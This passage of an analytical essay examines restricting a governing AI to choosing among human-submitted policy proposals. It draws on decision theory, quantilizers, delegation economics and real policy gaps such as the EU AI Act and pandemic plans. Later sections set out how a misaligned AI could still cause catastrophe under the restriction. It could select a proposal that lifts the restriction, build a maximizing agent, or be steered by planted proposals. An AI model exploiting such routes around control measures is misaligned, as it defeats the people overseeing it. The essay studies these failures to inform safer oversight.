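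The same could happen to the officials. If they gave the opposition a 40% chance largely because many new voters had registered, the opposition's chances should fall by more than the government's, since copied voters would explain the registrations equally well. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to such counterexamples by separating two steps. People first work out what is now possible, and only then decide how likely each possibility is. For proposers, this may mean rewriting policies for problems they thought they already understood.

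### Knowing that something is missing

People who have been surprised before may expect more surprises, even if they cannot say what they will be. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), a decision-maker adds the outcome "none of the above" to the ones she can describe. She gives it a probability, and a value that reflects whether the unknown frightens or excites her.

Their example is a choice between an established medicine and a new one that did better in tests but could have unforeseen side effects. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, the old medicine is worth 70, because it succeeds 70% of the time and has no unforeseen effects. The new one has a 75% chance of success, a 15% chance of failure and a 10% chance of an unforeseen outcome. If that outcome has value *u*, the new medicine is worth 75 + 0.1*u*, so the patient should prefer it if she puts *u* above −50.

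Discoveries can increase this sense of ignorance as well as reduce it. Karni and Vierø note that explorers of the Earth had less left to find after each voyage, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure raised many new questions. A society in which AI is speeding up research may well become more aware of what it doesn't know. However, their theory covers only unknown outcomes, and they leave unknown actions for later work. People could therefore use the theory to prepare for unnoticed problems, but not to judge how much to expect from remedies they haven't yet imagined.

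Steele and Stefánsson think people should expect to have missed something when a situation is new or very complex, and give radical technological change as a prime example. They discuss spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. A policymaker might favour this in every scenario she can describe and still reasonably decide against it because of scenarios she can't describe. People can also run experiments to uncover what they have missed, and plan how they will respond to what they find. Steele and Stefánsson take it as a sign that someone expects to discover new possibilities if she will pay to postpone a choice even though every plan she can think of is already available.

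A society with a governing AI could do something similar by favouring policies that are easy to reverse. It could also add a catch-all proposal for the AI to handle whatever nobody foresaw, though this would give the AI back much of the freedom that the menu restriction takes away.

### Why known remedies go unproposed

A policy can be missing from the menu even when somebody knows of it, because nobody submits it. The political scientist John Kingdon studied how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He compared policy ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup". Specialists circulate ideas in papers and conversations, combine and revise them, and drop most of them. An idea is more likely to survive if it is technically workable, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and seems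 likely to win over politicians and the public.

Much of the screening therefore happens before any official sees a proposal. A specialist who thought of limiting copying with permits might never write the idea up, because no legislature would pass it. This reason would no longer apply under a governing AI, which needs no majority to select a policy. But specialists might keep their old habits, and would still worry about what their colleagues think. A state that wanted a fuller menu could accept anonymous proposals, or pay people to write up ideas they had dismissed as politically hopeless.

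Kingdon also found that major change tends to come when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, often only briefly. The economist Milton Friedman had made a similar point in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas that are "lying around". He thought economists like himself should develop alternatives and keep them available until they became politically possible. Friedman had argued for floating exchange rates in 1953, and the major economies adopted them only after the fixed-rate system collapsed in the early 1970s.

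Under the menu restriction, the AI may choose only among ideas that people have already proposed. Friedman made his proposal about twenty years before the crisis that made it relevant. If change came ten times faster, a similar crisis might arrive after two years, leaving much less time to develop an alternative. A decades-old idea may also fit badly because its author had an older problem in mind.

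### Hard cases

Sometimes no feasible policy is adequate. For example, public funds might be unable to support both the existing humans and all the copies, whatever the state does. In that case there is no coverage gap, and removing the menu restriction would not give people an adequate policy, though it might give them a better one. If they need a score of 90, the best policy on the menu scores 60, and the best feasible policy scores 80, then the restriction lowers the best score they can get by 20 points.

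Delay can make a policy useless. Permits might have worked last year, before companies made fifty million copies, but they might not work now. If no other policy would work now either, the gap has technically closed, even though people are worse off than when it was open. An assessment should therefore cover the whole period and include the harm that results when a remedy stops working before anyone proposes it.

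In other cases two proposals would be adequate together but not separately. A basic income for humans may be unaffordable, while a tax on the profits from copying raises money but leaves people without wages. The tax could pay for the income. If the AI may select only one proposal, the menu has a gap until someone submits the two as a package. Letting the AI combine proposals freely closes the gap, but thirty proposals can be combined in more than a billion ways, and nobody will have considered most of the results. A limit of two at a time would leave 435 pairs, few enough for people to check.

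The hardest cases are those where people disagree about what is adequate. Suppose everyone accepts the forecasts of 103 for the best policy on the menu and 120 for the best feasible one. The owners of the copying companies would settle for 102, office workers need 110, and some of the copies (if their interests count) need 125. The owners see no gap, the workers see one, and the copies think no feasible policy is good enough. Saying for whom there is a gap is clearer than looking for a single answer. Who writes the proposals also matters. The owners have no reason to look for a better policy, so if only they can submit one, the menu may never include a policy that is adequate for the workers.

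## Gaps found in real policy, from AI law to pandemic plans

No state has yet let an AI govern by choosing among human proposals, so the evidence on missing policies comes from human government. Researchers can count the subjects that existing laws and bills leave out, or examine a failed plan to find what it lacked.

### Counting what AI policy covers

The largest such count covers laws, bills, regulations and standards that deal directly with AI. The documents come from an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, which worked with the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group. According to CSET's April 2026 announcement, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the project has classified more than 1,000 of these documents.

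A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. CSET and the MIT group chose it after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on the same six documents. A document scores 1 if it never mentions the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it describes in detail what someone must do. A document gets credit only for discussing the risk itself, so a law that creates an oversight board gets none under "governance failure" unless it explains how such a board might fail.

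Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, give exact counts for the 684 documents that US federal authorities proposed or enacted between January 2020 and January 2026. Some of the highest and lowest are:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
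| Failures of governance | 267 | 107 |
| Unreliable or insufficiently capable AI | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive pressure among developers | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interactions among several AI systems | 9 | 1 |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

Nearly half of the 684 documents mention security, but none mentions the welfare of AI systems. The society with copyable workers would need policies on the subjects at the bottom of the table. An AI that could choose only from these documents would find nothing on whether the copies should vote, though it would find plenty on protecting them from hackers.

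Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write most about risks that fit an existing regulatory category, such as privacy, and least about harms that build up indirectly or that nobody is clearly responsible for. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) found a similar pattern using a different list of 29 risks. Franklin scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company frameworks on each risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enforceable provisions. The average score was 0.64. Risks related to controlling AI averaged 1.04, while economic risks averaged only 0.30. Franklin attributes this difference to the tools that the people writing these documents already had.

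A low count does not prove a coverage gap, because CSET's archive mostly excludes general laws. In a separate survey, 272 experts typically rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the federal documents on any broad group of risks mention finance. But banks already have to obey many rules, and fraud is illegal with or without AI, so the fallback may be adequate where the documents leave gaps. Many of the 684 documents are bills that never became law. Including them suits the question of what a menu would contain, since a menu consists of proposals, though it would be a flaw in a study of regulation.

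The scores are rough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to score a document too high when it contains language about governance. For this reason, the *AI Governance Map*, an older page of the project, warned readers not to rely on the high rank of "governance failure". The initiative is still conducting a systematic validation study. If the model errs mainly by scoring too high, the very low counts are more believable than the high ones. Most of the archive comes from the United States and is in English, so these results don't show what the rest of the world has left out.

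A more basic problem is that researchers can count omissions only against an existing list. The MIT list had 23 risks when it was new, according to Kobie's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, and now has 24. A count using the earlier list would not have revealed a shortage of policies on the missing risk, because the list had no row for it. Franklin had the same difficulty with unsupervised AI agents and cross-border emergencies, neither of which fitted neatly into any of the 29 categories. If a risk is missing from every list, people will probably learn of it only when something goes wrong.

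### A law on AI without rules for general-purpose models

On April 21, 2021, the European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The *Explanatory Memorandum* described it as "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices". The proposal was meant to address the risks of "specific uses of AI", which it sorted into four levels. Software for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, so its provider would have to meet strict requirements.

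This works for software with a definite purpose. A general-purpose model can screen job applicants, write poems or write computer viruses, and its developer may not know how it is being used. The Commission had written no rules for such models, although OpenAI had announced GPT-3 the year before. Officials would be able to add uses to the high-risk list, but a general-purpose model is not a use, so a longer list would still not have covered its developer.

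Negotiators soon noticed general-purpose AI and proposed to exempt it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise draft of November 29 from the body where national governments negotiate EU law, added an article on such systems. Under this article, selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the exemption became hard to defend. The European Parliament proposed obligations for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a version that December. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, as the law firm CMS (2026) notes. Those rules began to apply more than four years after the original proposal and 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

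Of the five kinds of gap, this was mainly the kind where a policy fits only roughly. The 2021 proposal would have covered a general-purpose model once a company had turned it into a hiring tool, but it placed no requirements on the company that trained the model. The gap then stayed open because of delay, even after people had a remedy.

The EU's slow procedure also helped, because negotiators could still amend the bill when ChatGPT appeared. A governing AI might have adopted the 2021 text on the day the Commission submitted it, and people would then have had to notice the gaps and submit a new proposal to fill them.

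In the meantime, officials and companies improvised. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023 under privacy law that predated it, and later fined OpenAI €15 million, according to the newsletter techieray. An appeal court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. Privacy law let the authority question how OpenAI handled personal data, but it was little help with other risks, such as a model that could assist a hacker.

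Developers wrote their own safety frameworks. Franklin gave Anthropic's framework 2.3 out of 3 on controlling AI and the AI Act 1.3, but Anthropic's framework got only 0.3 on economic risks. No company framework was enforceable. These improvised measures probably helped, but mostly with problems that companies already had a reason to work on.

The harm from this gap is hard to estimate. No famous disaster between 2021 and 2025 happened because the EU lacked rules for these models, so existing law may have been adequate for most of that time.

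### Rules that were not ready and a ban that was missing

Having the right policy in a statute wasn't enough either. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were some of the national supervisory authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It came into force six days before the old deadline.

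A governing AI could have selected the high-risk rules in seconds and still faced the same wait, because people had not written the standards or set up the authorities. A proposal that depends on an unwritten standard isn't yet feasible, even if the AI is allowed to choose it. Proposers would need to include these practical parts from the start, so a good proposal would take longer to write.

The omnibus also filled a gap found after the Act's adoption. It banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to remove the clothes from photographs of real people. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to the scandal over the chatbot Grok, whose users produced such images in large numbers around the beginning of 2026. The ban applies from December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, so the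 EU took less than a year to respond.

This was much faster than the response to general-purpose models, partly because lawmakers already had a bill open and partly because almost everyone agreed on the remedy. The ban still needed careful drafting to allow medical images, virtual try-on services and art that nobody could mistake for a photograph. The European Union also had to decide how to treat general image generators that people misuse. Their providers break the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and they have not taken reasonable precautions. A hurried proposal to "ban AI that produces nude images" would have filled the gap but also restricted medical imaging in hospitals.

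### Pandemic plans and the measures they advised against

In October 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance that matched non-drug measures against pandemic influenza to the severity of the outbreak. It recommended hand washing in any epidemic, for instance, but advised governments to consider closing workplaces only in an extraordinarily severe one. A summary table listed contact tracing, quarantine for people exposed to infection, screening of travellers and border closures as not recommended in any circumstances, though the text made a few exceptions, such as border closures by small island nations in a severe pandemic. The guidance had no entry for a general order that healthy people stay at home.

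Governments had adopted all of these within six months. China closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, on January 23, 2020, just over three weeks after authorities there reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Italy ordered everyone in the country to stay at home from March 10. New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners on March 19.

Experts had screened out tracing and quarantine for reasons that made sense for influenza, the disease the plan was written for. One case of flu leads to the next in about three days, so by the time officials find a patient's contacts, some have already infected others. The early strains of COVID-19 took roughly five days, which gave tracers a better chance of reaching contacts in time. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 found in 2024 that the government there had also prepared for the wrong pandemic.

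The stay-at-home order was missing because many specialists assumed that no democracy would accept it, not because nobody could imagine it. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the British government, told *The Times* in December 2020 that he and his colleagues had thought Europe couldn't get away with what China did, until Italy did it. They had ruled the policy out before any minister had to consider it, much as Kingdon's specialists in Washington dropped ideas that seemed politically hopeless.

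At least one failure in 2020 was a delay in using an available policy rather than a gap. The 2019 guidance conditionally recommended face masks for the general public in a severe pandemic, but the WHO did not encourage governments to promote them until June 2020.

Departing from the plan had mixed results. New Zealand stopped the virus from spreading within the country for long periods and had very few deaths before vaccines arrived. South Korea traced contacts on a large scale, using powers created after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. India gave its more than 1.3 billion people about four hours' notice of a national lockdown, which left millions of migrant workers far from home without wages or transport. Many countries closed schools for much longer than planners had expected, and children fell behind. Researchers still disagree about how much stay-at-home orders added to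 what frightened people were already doing voluntarily.

India's lockdown shows the danger of filling policy gaps in a hurry. The government adopted a policy for the virus without noticing the problem it would create for migrants. A governing AI could have forecast that problem and rejected the lockdown if it would do more harm than good, but it could not have added trains and food for the migrants unless somebody had proposed them.

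### What slow cases can show about fast change

These cases are poor evidence of how common policy gaps are, because they include only gaps that somebody found. If nobody realised that a policy could have prevented a harm, that harm is missing from the record. Famous failures also attract more attention than plans that worked. The cases are better evidence of how people fill a gap once they know of it, and how long that takes.

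These delays would be much more serious if technology changed faster. About 26 months passed between the Commission's proposal and the Parliament's rules for general-purpose models. At ten times the present pace, technology would change as much in that time as it now does in more than two decades. Even uncontroversial laws can be slow. Hung and colleagues found that one AI-related provision took 664 days from proposal to enactment, though it only created research fellowships at the National Weather Service. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

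The pandemic is probably a better guide to fast change than the AI Act, because infections could double in a few days while ministers were still discussing them. Governments filled gaps within weeks, but the virus reached some countries before others, so Italy could learn from Wuhan and Britain from Italy. Governments might not have that advantage again, because a software company can release a dangerous product in a hundred countries at once, leaving none of them an earlier example to copy.

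Governments in 2020 could also set their plans aside. An AI under the menu restriction cannot, although people could get much the same result by submitting the missing measures as new proposals. If anyone had been allowed to submit proposals, somebody would surely have suggested by February 2020 that the border be closed. The AI still could not have chosen that measure if the officials vetting proposals had used the WHO's table and rejected everything listed as not recommended in any circumstances.

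## How much protection the menu restriction gives

The menu restriction can keep an AI from closing a border in a pandemic, but it can also keep the AI from carrying out a disastrous plan that only a very powerful search would find. How much protection it gives depends on how often people themselves propose disastrous plans and how strongly the AI favours those plans over others. Research on AI systems that partly imitate people and on the economics of delegation helps to answer this, but neither was developed for a governing AI, so the results need some adapting.

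### Drawing lots among the best proposals

Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. For a governing AI, this would be the proposal distribution, or how likely human proposers are to put forward each policy. A quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one of those at random. If *q* is 1, it ignores its ranking and imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it takes the best action that a person might conceivably take.

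The limit on harm follows in two steps. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q*, which makes each remaining action up to 1/*q* times as likely as before. So for every action

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

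expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth therefore does at most 10 times as much expected harm as adopting a human proposal at random would, and one that draws from the top hundredth does at most 100 times as much. This limit holds however wrong the AI's values are, because the argument for it doesn't depend on the AI's goal.

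Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely proposals, one of which would do 1,000 units of harm while the rest would do none. Adopting a proposal at random does 1 unit of harm on average. If the AI ranks the harmful proposal first but quantilizes, drawing at random from its top hundred, it picks that proposal one time in a hundred, for an expected harm of 10. An AI that always picks its top-ranked proposal does 1,000 units of harm. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

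A quantilizer's guarantee, that its expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the average proposal's harm, holds only if harm is never negative. Suppose half of all proposals have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the average harm is zero. If the AI's ranking puts the harmful half on top, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will do 1,000 units of harm every time, although any multiple of the average is zero. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the guarantees of quantilization, plain imitation and plain optimisation. A quantilizer has the best guarantee if the benefits that the designers forgot have an upper limit. If only the forgotten harms have a limit, either imitation or optimisation has a better one. If neither has a limit, only imitation guarantees anything. Public policies can have very large benefits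 that nobody wrote into an AI's goal, so a government could not be sure that the forgotten benefits are limited.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple computer games in which the stated goal differed from what the designer wanted. In the pinball game, for example, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating. Programs that maximised the stated goal did badly by the designer's measure in all three games, and quantilizers trained on human play did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot game. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game for which the theory gave any guarantee. These small experiments support staying close to human behaviour more than they support selecting from it. *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on the LessWrong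 forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

### The best of a thousand proposals

Under the menu restriction, the AI picks the proposal it ranks highest rather than one at random, so the length of the menu matters.

Suppose that each proposal has the same small chance *p* of being catastrophic, independently of the others, and that the AI will always prefer a catastrophic proposal if it finds one. A menu of *n* proposals is entirely free of catastrophes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the AI chooses a catastrophe with probability

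1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one proposal in 100,000 is catastrophic, the risk grows like this:

| Proposals on the menu | Chance that the AI chooses a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

A quantilizer that drew from the top tenth of the same proposals would have at most a 0.01% chance of choosing a catastrophe, however long the menu was. But it would usually miss the best policy, and people may not like having their laws chosen at random.

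A longer menu is also more likely to contain an adequate policy. In the earlier example, each proposer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking of the shared vote, so at least one of 5,000 proposers would almost certainly think of it. But if each also submitted one proposal with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic, the risk of a catastrophe would be up to 5%.

These figures are upper limits, because few value errors would make every catastrophe attractive to the AI. An AI that cares about health and income but not privacy would still reject a proposal to start a nuclear war. If its error made only one catastrophic proposal in ten attractive, the risk from a menu of 100,000 would fall from 63% to 9.5%. Nobody has measured *p*, but it is presumably lower for officials who have to defend their ideas in public than for an anonymous website.

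However, these figures are for a single decision. A hundred decisions, each from a fresh menu of 1,000, together carry the same 63% risk as one decision from a menu of 100,000. A government that has to replace its laws ten times as often will reach the same total risk in a tenth of the time.

Some proposals would also undo the restriction. Someone will eventually propose that the AI do whatever it thinks best, and an AI that picks its favourite proposal may well choose that one. MIRI describes a similar worry about agents that aim only for a "good enough" result, since they could get one by building a second agent that maximises. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely would, but an AI choosing from a menu could do it if even one person suggested it.

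A more general objection to quantilizers is that they are only weaker optimizers. Picking from the top thousandth of a distribution is roughly like drawing a thousand samples and taking the best. Naming one option out of a thousand takes about ten bits, so the quantilizer resembles a perfect optimizer that can give only a ten-bit answer. Researchers had already considered limiting an AI's output this way, and many were not satisfied with it.

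The comparison is fair, and it applies even more directly to the menu restriction, which limits the AI to naming an entry on a list. But the effect of choosing ten binary digits depends on what is on the list. If a thousand legislators each write one policy on street crime, the worst policy the AI can choose is one that a legislator wrote. But if the digits select a program for the AI to run, even one of the thousand programs could be enough for people to lose control of the AI.

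The objection has force when good human proposals are rare. If one human proposal in ten solves a problem, picking from the top tenth is enough, and expected harm rises at most tenfold. If only one in a million solves it, the AI has to search about a million proposals, and expected harm could rise as much as a millionfold. Good proposals are likely to be rare for unfamiliar problems, so the menu restriction gives the least protection on those problems, where people most need the AI to find something unusual.

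### Taking away what the AI likes too much

Counting proposals treats them all as equally likely to be dangerous. Economists who study delegation pay more attention to which options a menu contains. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the subject to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis. In the basic problem, which Holmström also treats in *On The Theory of Delegation*, someone in charge has to rely on an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The person in charge cannot correct this with payments and can only decide which actions the agent may take. Melumad and Shibano analysed a continuous range of actions in 1991. Armstrong and Vickers later studied a limited number of separate options, which is closer to a menu, but in their version the agent finds the options and the person in charge decides which to allow.

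The simplest case involves a single number, such as the threat of terrorism in a country. Suppose the threat lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and only the AI knows it. The AI chooses a level of surveillance. Its preferred level equals the threat, while people value their privacy and prefer a level that is lower by *b*. Their loss is the square of the distance between the level they get and the level they want.

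If the AI has full discretion, surveillance is always too high by *b*, so the loss is *b*².

People could instead fix one level in advance. Their best choice is the average of the levels they would want, and their loss is then 1/12, the variance of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A better rule lets the AI choose any level up to a cap. When the threat is above the cap, the AI chooses the cap, so people should set it at the average level they would want in those situations. If the cap is *c*, threats above it average (*c* + 1)/2, and people want (*c* + 1)/2 − *b*. Setting this equal to *c* gives a cap of 1 − 2*b*. Below the cap, the loss is *b*² as before. Above it, the error is spread evenly between *b* too high and *b* too low, which gives an average loss of *b*²/3. The threat exceeds the cap with probability 2*b*, so the total is

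(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

| How far the AI's aim is from people's (*b*) | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the best cap | Loss with one fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

When the AI's aim is off by 0.1, the best cap is 0.8 and reduces the loss by 13%. Fixing a single policy, which is the shortest possible menu, makes the loss more than eight times as large as it is under full discretion. When the aim is off by 0.5, the best cap is zero, which leaves the AI no discretion.

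A cap of 0.8 removes the top fifth of the range. If people removed the bottom fifth instead, the AI would have to choose at least 0.2 even when there was hardly any threat. The menu would be just as long, but the loss would rise from 0.0100 to 0.0167. Restriction protects people by removing the options that the AI chooses more readily than they would. A short menu of the wrong options can be worse than no restriction.

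Restricting the AI to human proposals could have much the same effect as a cap. If people seldom propose more surveillance than they would ever accept, the highest levels will be missing from the menu without anyone having to ban them. But the missing policies may not be the ones the AI rates too highly. People might also fail to propose low levels of surveillance because they have grown used to high ones.

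Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, reach a similar conclusion about an AI that may be either aligned with its designer or actively hostile. Their AI decides which patients receive a risky treatment, and the designer fixes the share who get it. Each treatment counts as 1 if it helps the patient and −1 if it harms them. In one example, the treatment would help 4/9 of patients, and the designer tells the AI to treat that share. With unlimited information, a friendly AI treats exactly the patients who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, while a hostile one treats only patients who would be harmed, for a payoff of −4/9. Any freedom that helps the friendly AI therefore helps the hostile one equally.

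The designer can do better by limiting the AI's information unevenly. The data may identify people who will certainly benefit, but must never single out a group in which fewer than a third would. If the AI treats one patient in six, the best case is now a payoff of 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, so the possible gain is three times the possible loss. A menu limits options instead of information, but people could apply the same test to each entry by asking how much damage it would do if an enemy chose when to use it. A programme to vaccinate children would pass more easily than a power to detain people without trial.

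People can also control what goes on the menu by limiting the AI to certain subjects. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that handing over every kind of decision makes sense only if the AI's values are nearly perfect. Handing over particular kinds can be reasonable even if the AI is moderately misaligned, as long as it knows sufficiently more than people do. For instance, a government might let the AI choose among proposals on traffic or disease control but keep decisions about elections and policing for itself.

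### Delegation without reliable odds

The best cap in the surveillance example depends on the assumption that every threat level is equally likely. In a fast-changing world, people may have no idea how likely different situations are. Several economists studied this case in 2026.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges each rule by the loss it causes in the worst possible situation. It proves that no fixed menu can guarantee a loss below *b*² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Full discretion achieves this bound when *b* is at most 1/2, and a single fixed policy achieves it when *b* is larger. Under the cap of 0.8, if the threat is 1, people want surveillance of 0.9 and get 0.8. They lose 0.0100, exactly what they would lose with no cap. The cap lowers only the average loss, which can't be computed without the odds.

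A lottery over menus can improve the guarantee. In the model of He and colleagues, people want the action to equal the situation, and the agent wants it higher by *b*. When *b* is 1/2, the best single menu has a worst-case loss of 0.25. A lottery that fixes the policy at 1/4 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1, lowers that loss to 0.1875. It helps because fixing the policy works well when the situation is low and discretion works well when it is high.

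The best rule of all lowers it to about 0.166. This rule always offers one low default and always forbids the actions just above that default. Beyond this gap, the agent may sometimes choose from a range whose limits are random. The agent must either keep the default or make a large change, so it can't routinely take a little more than the default. A governing AI, for example, might be able to leave surveillance law alone or choose among substantial reforms, but not expand the existing system slightly every month.

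The menu restriction helps less against small value errors. When *b* is 0.1, He and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.009999, compared with 0.01 under full discretion. But their rule remains the best even if people know only an upper limit on *b*, which is useful because nobody is likely to know exactly how far an AI's values are from their own.

Related work reaches somewhat different rules. *Random Cap* (2026) recommends drawing an upper limit at random, while the best rule in *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) may accommodate the agent in some situations, randomise in others and give one answer for the rest. *Random Cap* describes its result as a benchmark rather than a universal claim, because it assumes the agent's bias is the same in every situation. If the bias varies, people may need random limits at both ends of the range.

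A steady bias is a doubtful assumption for a governing AI. An AI that ignores privacy would be only slightly wrong about cameras in railway stations but very wrong about recording every home. Its error could be small in every situation people had tested and large in the first one unlike them.

### Whether human authorship makes a policy safe

The case for the menu restriction assumes that people rarely propose catastrophes. This is plausible for policies that suit the world in which they were proposed, but a proposal can stay on the menu after that world has changed.

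Suppose someone who wants to give immigrants a say proposes that anyone who has worked in the country for a year may vote. The proposal is harmless while all workers are human, but once companies can copy workers, it would let the largest company choose the government. An AI whose designers gave weight to economic growth and none to self-government might select it for that reason. If changes such as the copying of workers raised the share of catastrophic proposals from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the risk from a menu of 1,000 proposals would rise from 1% to 63%, as it would if the menu became a hundred times longer.

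The quantilizer has the same weakness. Carey's guarantees require that human behaviour show whatever the designers left out of the AI's goal. People who reject home surveillance show that they value privacy, but a voting proposal written before anyone had thought of copied workers doesn't show what its author would want for them. A state could let proposals expire after a year unless somebody resubmits them. This would make authors reconsider old ideas but would also shorten the menu.

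The fallback may be dangerous too. Armstrong and O'Rorke could treat a blank answer as safe because nobody's life depended on their Oracle, but a country depends on its government. If existing law already gives every copied worker a vote, the AI can let the copying company win an election by selecting none of the proposals. Fudenberg and Liang's designer can ignore the AI more safely by treating everyone or no one, whichever is better on average, but only because the designer knows how often the treatment works. People in a new situation may know much less about their old laws.

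People write proposals for many reasons, and some of them can be bribed or misled, so catastrophic proposals may not turn up only by chance, as the calculation with *p* assumed. If a company knows what the AI's values overlook, it can write a single proposal that exploits the error, and the AI will choose it however long the menu is. A quantilizer would be harder to exploit this way. With 1,000 equally weighted proposals and a draw from the top hundred, one planted proposal has at most a 1% chance of being chosen. But a company that submitted a hundred variations of the same plan could fill the whole top tenth. A state would have to limit how many proposals each person or organisation can submit, and detect when supposedly independent citizens all work for the same employer.

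Even honest proposers would adapt to the AI's choices. After a few years they would know what kinds of policy it tends to select, and anyone who wanted a proposal adopted would write it to suit. If the AI ignored privacy, people would learn that privacy safeguards cost money and never helped a proposal win, and would stop including them. The menu would then contain less and less of the information about human values that made it a safeguard, even if the AI never persuaded or deceived anyone.

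Finally, a sequence of choices can be harmful even when each choice is harmless. Suppose one ministry proposes cameras in stations, another proposes a national register of faces, and a third proposes letting the police search any public database. Each proposal might be reasonable alone, but together they would let the police follow anybody through a city, which perhaps none of the ministries wanted. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

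If an AI draws from the top tenth at every step, each choice can be up to ten times as likely as it would be for people. Over ten steps these factors multiply, so a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. A series of policies that people would happen to choose once in ten billion tries could therefore become certain. An AI could avoid this by choosing a complete ten-year programme at once, since the tenfold limit would then apply to the whole programme. But in a fast-changing world, most of that programme would be obsolete before the AI had carried it out.

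A limit on the total might be more practical. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent who makes two decisions and wants both actions to be too high. In its main example, if the agent's bias is 1/2 or more, separate limits would leave no discretion over either decision. Limiting the sum of the two actions does better, because the agent can still decide how to divide the total. An AI that always wanted too much surveillance might still know which of two cities needed it more, and a fixed national limit on surveillance would let people use that knowledge. The same limit could cover a series of decisions about stations, registers and databases. People would have to set it before the series began, which they can do only for harms they already know how to add up.

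## What the menu restriction costs when the world outgrows the menu

A cap on surveillance protects people as long as threats stay within the range they expected. If a much larger threat appears, the cap stops the AI from taking measures they would want. The menu restriction has the same drawback whenever the world changes faster than people write proposals. Whether the protection is still worth having depends on how much of the new world the menu covers and how much the AI's values differ from people's.

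### When an outdated menu still helps

Suppose the severity of the next epidemic lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and the AI chooses how strict the response is. The AI wants the strictness to equal the severity. People care more about freedom of movement and want a response milder by *b*. Their loss is the squared error, as in the surveillance example.

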